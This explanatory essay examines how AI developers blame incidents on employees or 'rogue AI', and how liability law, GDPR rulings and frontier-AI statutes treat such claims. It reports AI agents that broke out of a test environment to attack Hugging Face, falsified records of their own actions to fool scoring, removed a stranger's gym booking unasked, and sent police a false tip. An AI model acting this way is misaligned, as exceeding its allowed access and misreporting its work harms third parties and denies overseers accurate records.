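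Otherwise, OpenAI acknowledged its own failures. It wrote that the incident should never have occurred, and named its missing safeguards and weak handling of early warnings as causes, alongside the models' behaviour. CyberScoop summarised the report as describing a failure of alignment as much as of security. In the first days, readers could easily have taken "rogue AI" as an excuse, but the company's fuller account mostly abandoned that excuse.

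Some people blamed the victims because the agents had used passwords and access keys that their owners had left exposed on the internet. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University said of some of the smaller break-ins that "the front door was left open", according to The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*, which adds that the model still took advantage. Careless owners made the attacks easier, but they had no say in whether OpenAI's agents would be on the internet looking for keys.

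### Whether "human error" plays down what the models did

The best evidence about the models' conduct comes from two researchers from the evaluation nonprofit METR and one from Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and then took part. They also worked out how to falsify the records of their own actions, because they wrongly expected the scoring software to check those records. About 7% of the records the researchers examined contained small falsifications.

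A wrong setting does not explain that. Some agents on the same message board refused to take part, and OpenAI quotes one that called the attack "clearly unethical". The circumstances made the attack possible but not inevitable, so what the models had learned to do in training also matters.

This also happens outside tests. Lu and Bengio describe an Australian who asked a personal agent running on Claude whether it could move him up a waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling, and removed the person at the front of the queue. Nobody had told it to, and it couldn't restore the booking when he asked.

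"Human error" can therefore mislead as badly as "rogue AI", because it suggests that a more careful employee would have solved the problem. But Toner says that even the best scientists and engineers still don't know how to prevent such behaviour. This doesn't excuse anyone, because developers who cannot yet train the behaviour out depend on isolation and monitoring, which they do know how to provide and which were weak in these cases. OpenAI later found that running a model with the instructions and software it uses for customers could cut the model's tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold.

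In their independent review, Wijk and colleagues examined only what the agents did, not OpenAI's investigation, its planned repairs or the earlier incidents in training. The period OpenAI set for them began on 26 June, which excluded the warning in late May. They said that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outside researchers had affected some judgement calls in drafting, but they stood by their conclusions. The public evidence about the managers' part comes from OpenAI's own report and from messages that employees showed to a newspaper. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of its four incidents, which could go further because it includes access to staff as well as records.

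On the published evidence, management's decisions explain more of the Hugging Face breach than anything else, and no single employee's mistake accounts for it. The models' behaviour was also a cause, and Lu and Bengio are right that many of the failures in these incidents involved both the model and the system around it. But OpenAI's staff had seen some of that behaviour in May, and the company chose to run the tests without the monitor, a decision it could have reversed at any time. The contractor's mistake and Anthropic's failure to check the contractor's work were both necessary causes of Anthropic's incidents. Executives at both developers, unlike the models or the on-call staff, could have required a second barrier before a test began.

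In late September OpenAI disclosed that its new safeguards had failed to stop its latest model from reaching the internet, and that a review had found earlier cases that nobody had noticed. It paused training of its most advanced models. A few days later, according to the Times, it decided not to release the newest one, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of security concerns that its researchers had raised.

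## How the law treats a failure blamed on one employee

Publicly blaming an employee may persuade some readers, but it is much less useful to a company in court. The law generally holds a company responsible for what its staff do at work, and judges in the United States and Europe have asked how the company enforced the instruction the employee broke. The newer statutes for AI developers deal with disasters, and a chatbot's offensive replies will usually fall below their thresholds.

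### When a company answers for a disobedient employee

Under vicarious liability, an employer is legally responsible for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If a delivery driver hits a cyclist during a round, the cyclist can sue the delivery company, but usually not if the driver had borrowed the van for a day at the beach. The main exception to the rule is for acts outside what lawyers call the scope of employment.

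Liability also requires a wrong that the law recognises. Someone who asked Grok about baseball and got a paragraph on South Africa probably had no grounds to sue.

American courts have applied the same idea to crimes. The best-known example is *United States v. Hilton Hotels Corporation* (1972), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Hotels, restaurants and their suppliers in Portland, Oregon, had formed an association to attract conventions. It asked suppliers to contribute 1% of their sales to member hotels, and the hotels agreed to buy less from suppliers that didn't pay. Such an agreement is an illegal boycott under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law.

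One of the defendants, Western International Hotels, said that its employee had disobeyed orders. Its president testified that the boycott was against company policy. The manager of its Portland hotel and his assistant said they had twice told the purchasing agent not to take part. The agent confirmed this and admitted threatening a supplier anyway, out of personal anger at the supplier's representative. The jury convicted the company, and the appeals court upheld the conviction.

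The trial judge had told the jury that a company is responsible for what its agents do on its behalf in their "general line of work", even if they break its instructions or stated policy. The judge included anything that outsiders could reasonably assume the agents had authority to do. The appeals court agreed, noting that the purchasing agent had complete authority over where the hotel bought its supplies. It added that telling staff to stay out of the boycott was no defence unless the company also enforced the order "by means commensurate with the obvious risks".

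That test fits the earlier example of the chatbot and the banks well. Writing instructions for the chatbot was the engineer's general line of work, and users had every reason to assume that the company stood behind them. The rule requiring review would correspond to the hotel manager's two warnings. The company would be in much the same position as Western International if that rule was only a sentence on an internal web page. It could at least argue that its enforcement matched the risk if its software blocked unapproved releases and the engineer had to use a logged emergency override.

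ByteDance's intern is harder to classify, since an employee who sabotages his employer's work out of resentment is hardly acting on its behalf. But the purchasing agent also had a personal motive, and his employer still lost. The court did not have to decide how much spite puts an employee's act outside the scope of his job, because Western International had objected only to the point about disobeyed instructions.

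*Hilton* is a limited guide to AI failures because the court relied on features of antitrust crime: the company keeps the profits, senior managers have often taken part or known about it, and in a large business it is hard to work out who was responsible. An unauthorized prompt edit may have none of these features. It earns the company nothing, and a log can show which account made it. The Sherman Act also does not generally require proof that anyone intended to break the law, which makes it easier to convict a company for an employee's act. The court acknowledged that some legal scholars thought it pointless to punish a company instead of the people who broke the law, particularly if those people acted without authorization, but it left that choice to the legislature.

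Careful training doesn't necessarily protect a company either. In *United States v. Armour & Co* (1948), employees had knowingly broken wartime price controls, and the company showed that it had gone to considerable lengths to teach them the rules. The Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, said it was "too late in the day" to argue that an offence an employee committed within the scope of his authority could not be attributed to the company.

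Good controls can still matter earlier, when prosecutors decide whether to charge a company and what settlement to accept. The September 2024 version of the Justice Department's guidance on judging compliance programmes treats root-cause analysis as a sign of whether a programme works. Prosecutors ask which controls failed, whether the company found a systemic problem, and whether it missed earlier chances to notice. They also ask what the company has changed since, and whether it held managers accountable as well as the person who broke the rule.

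xAI's May statement would have done badly on these questions. It conceded that someone had got round code review but did not explain how, and it never mentioned the February incident, which was an earlier chance to notice. The guidance is not a law that every company must follow, though. It matters only when prosecutors suspect a crime, and nobody has suggested that the change to Grok's prompt was one.

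### The employee's mistake in European data protection law

The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, dealt directly with the human error explanation in *GP v juris GmbH* (2024). In November 2018, a German lawyer told juris, a legal database company, to stop using his personal data for marketing. He received two leaflets in January 2019, complained in April, and got another leaflet in May. He sued for compensation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

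juris answered that it had a system for handling objections and that an employee might not have followed instructions. Its other suggestion was that acting on these objections would have been excessively onerous. Under the GDPR a company avoids liability if it proves that it is "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage. The German court asked whether an individual's human error was enough for that.

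The Court of Justice held that a company can't avoid liability just by blaming an employee's failure. Employees may handle personal data only on the company's instructions, so the company has to make sure they apply those instructions correctly. If blaming an employee were enough, the right to compensation would lose much of its effect. To avoid liability, the company must prove that no breach of its own data protection duties, including its duty to have suitable security, caused the damage.

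The judgment thus puts the burden of proof under the GDPR on the company, which has to show that its controls did not fail. This is sensible because the company has the logs, whereas an outsider who doubts an explanation from xAI or Amazon has to find the failed control without them.

Meta's data exposure in March 2026 is the closest case in AI. Its spokesman said it wouldn't have happened if the engineer had known better or done other checks. If the exposed data included Europeans' personal data and one of them sued, Meta couldn't use that explanation as a defence and would have to justify its access settings. The claimant would still have to prove actual damage, however slight, because the court also held that a breach alone does not entitle anyone to compensation. That might be difficult if, as Meta said, there was no evidence that anyone had abused the access.

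The GDPR covers only personal data, so it has little to say about most of Grok's replies on South Africa.

### The rules written for AI developers

Four sets of rules deal specifically with the most advanced models: California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's Senate Bill 315, and the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Developers sign the Code voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, in the summer of 2025.

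| Rules | Position in December 2026 | Time allowed to report an incident | Must the report give a root cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | 15 days | No |
| EU Code, Safety and Security chapter | Covers developers that signed | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | No, but the regulator may ask for more |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Starts 1 January 2027, audits a year later | 72 hours | No |

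The three states' laws cover the same companies. A "frontier developer" is one that has trained a model, or started to, with more than 10^26 computing operations, which only the largest training runs exceed. A "large" frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. xAI almost certainly qualifies as large now that SpaceX owns it.

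*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company approaches "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". These processes concern catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The law doesn't mention code review or a second approval. The company chooses its own controls, and the law penalises it if it breaks its framework.

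A company can therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less. xAI left its promise about prompt review out of its framework, so breaking the promise would not by itself violate the framework. New York's wording is slightly stricter. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a description "in detail" of how the company "handles" these subjects, which gives officials a better basis for objecting to a vague description.

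California forbids a frontier developer from making "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models" or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also must not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban does not apply to a statement that was "made in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances". New York and Illinois have copied this almost word for word.

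The exception requires both good faith and reasonableness, and an early explanation may meet only the first condition. Someone like Volkswagen's Michael Horn, who may well have believed the explanation he repeated, could claim good faith. A court would have to decide separately whether it was reasonable to blame a few engineers without checking, and California's courts have not yet ruled on that question for AI companies.

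The penalties are small. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exception. The State of California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* applies the maximum to each violation and lets only the attorney general sue. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The penalties apply only to large developers, although smaller ones must also report incidents. New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeat violations.

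New York's act is the only one of the state laws that explicitly addresses blame. It states that its provisions do not prevent a large developer "from asserting that another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for harm. This protects a company's right to blame an employee, a contractor or a user, but does not guarantee that the argument will succeed. The act also does not change duties under other laws. It allows the state's new AI office, inside the Department of Financial Services, to consider requiring information after an incident. The office could use that power to ask which control had failed.

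Only Illinois will require outsiders to examine the controls. Its act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. California and New York require companies only to describe how they use outside assessors. The Illinois act is modelled substantially on those two states' laws, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

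As passed by the state senate, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an audit that includes "a detailed assessment of the large frontier developer's internal controls". The auditor must report any material deviation from the act's requirements, with "an explanation of any deviation and its rationale", and must examine whether the company has given senior people real responsibility for compliance by its employees and contractors. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The company must publish the report within 30 days but may redact it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the audits and the duty to have a framework both begin in 2028.

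The mention of contractors is useful because these laws place no duties on Irregular, the testing firm that admitted misconfiguring its tests, unless it trains frontier models itself. An Illinois auditor could still ask how Anthropic supervises a firm like that.

A federal executive order has put some pressure on state AI laws, but according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, displacing them would take further agency action or a court case. New York's governor signed the final amendment to the RAISE Act in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

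### xAI's statement under these rules

Suppose that in December 2026, after another night of Grok repeatedly raising "white genocide", xAI reposted its May 2025 statement, saying that somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt and that the company had investigated thoroughly and was adding checks.

California wouldn't require a report of an unauthorized prompt change that led a model to promote a conspiracy theory or praise Hitler. Its definition of a "critical safety incident" includes "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a model's weights, the numbers set in training, but not its prompt. Even a change to the weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Such replies also fall outside the other categories, which are harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer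 to evade controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

The thresholds would also exclude much more dangerous edits. If an xAI employee deleted the line telling Grok to refuse requests for help with a biological weapon, and a colleague restored it an hour later, California would require no report unless serious harm had followed. According to the Assembly's analysis, amendments narrowed some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". The narrower wording spares companies from reporting every slip, but it also keeps regulators from learning of a weakness while it's still easy to fix.

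If the incident qualified, a report on California's form would include its date, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of the incident, and whether it involved internal use of the model. xAI's statement already gave a date and a short description. With one more sentence on why the incident qualified and another on internal use, it could serve as a report without identifying the person's role, the text of the change, or how the person bypassed the review. A company that learns more later "may" file an amended report.

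The EU chapter would require more, since a signatory's report on a serious incident must analyse the root cause, including any safeguards that failed or were circumvented. xAI would then have to explain to the European Commission what it meant by "circumvented". But a serious incident under the AI Act means harm such as death, disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights. Grok's replies could qualify only as a breach of those duties. The case is arguable for posts that abuse people because of their ancestry but weak for off-topic claims about farmers.

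No rule in force would make xAI prove that it carried out its promised fix. An Illinois auditor could come closest from 2028, by asking to see the setting that blocks unreviewed changes. The audit concerns catastrophic risk, so xAI might object that a political prompt is irrelevant to it. But xAI's own framework counts the system prompt as a safeguard against serious crimes, which would undermine that objection.

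The framework might also affect how the ban on false statements applies. In May 2025, a claim about review of Grok's prompt concerned embarrassing replies. Once xAI had named the prompt as a safeguard, a false claim that nobody could change it alone would arguably mislead people about how the company manages catastrophic risk. An attorney general would have to show that the claim was false, which again depends on the logs.

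The laws would also do little for the blamed employee. Illinois protects "covered employees" who report violations or serious dangers, but it defines them as staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who edits prompts may not qualify. California's lawmakers removed contractors from the state's whistleblower protections before passing the bill, which leaves out people like the staff of a hired testing firm.

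The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents comes closer to being reportable under the law than anything Grok has said. The agents left their test environment and falsified some records of their actions, which looks like deceiving the developer to evade its controls. OpenAI could argue that they were taking a hacking test, but the law excludes only tests "designed to elicit this behavior", and this one was not meant to find out whether the agents would deceive their developer. The remaining question would be whether the episode showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The public may never learn how California's Office of Emergency Services judges the episode, because the law exempts these reports from public records requests.

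### Voluntary promises and strict liability

On 29 September 2026 xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a White House accord promising internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. These are roughly the safeguards that xAI lacked or did not disclose in 2025. The accord has no legal force, but a company that broke it would risk its reputation and its standing with the administration, much as xAI did when it failed to keep up its promise to publish Grok's prompts.

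The administration went further within weeks. According to *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026), Anthropic revealed in October that one of its internal research agents had tried to fill in visa applications on State Department forms and had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic did not tell the governments involved until months later, apparently because it had only recently found the incidents in its logs. The White House then ordered Anthropic and other leading developers to disclose any known "rogue AI" incidents immediately and help the affected organisations. Kahn calls the order the closest the administration had come to imposing a requirement on AI companies, since the earlier steps had been presented as voluntary.

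That order covers a gap in the state laws. Anthropic described the agent as "non-frontier", and California only encourages reports about models below its computing threshold. But the duty to report under the order depends on whether an incident is labeled rogue AI. A company that decides an employee's edit caused the trouble can say that the incident did not involve rogue AI and that it has nothing to disclose, while a company that blames its agent would have to report. Regulators could avoid this by requiring companies to disclose what happened, whatever they think caused it.

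Strict liability would make it matter less how a company labels a failure, because whoever causes harm is responsible for it, regardless of intent or negligence. Kahn gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many places must compensate anyone it hurts, even after taking precautions. An AI company under strict liability could not defend itself by saying that an engineer had broken a rule, a contractor had misconfigured a test or the model had behaved unexpectedly. Hugging Face, for instance, would need to show that OpenAI's agents had caused its losses, but not that OpenAI had been careless.

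Kahn reports that the idea was gaining support, but also lists objections: it might not work, it could hold back open-source AI, and it might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. The open-source objection is probably the strongest, because someone who gives a model away can't control what strangers do with it and earns nothing from them to pay for insurance. AI companies might enter their customers' businesses because a developer that must pay for a client's misuse of its model has a reason to do the client's work itself. The idea might not work because a company facing damages far beyond its assets cannot pay them, so the threat of larger damages adds little deterrence.

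Strict liability also makes it harder to learn why a failure happened. In a negligence case, the victim has to show what the company did wrong, so the lawyers demand the logs, the review settings and the messages between managers. Under strict liability, carelessness is irrelevant, so the court can award compensation without learning which control failed. A duty to report the root cause would fill that gap, but only the EU chapter currently has one.

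No regulator appears to have ruled on an AI developer's claim that an employee, an unauthorized change or a human error caused a failure. The closest decision, *GP v juris*, concerned marketing leaflets. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish summaries of reported incidents, but the law requires it to combine the reports and remove the companies' names.
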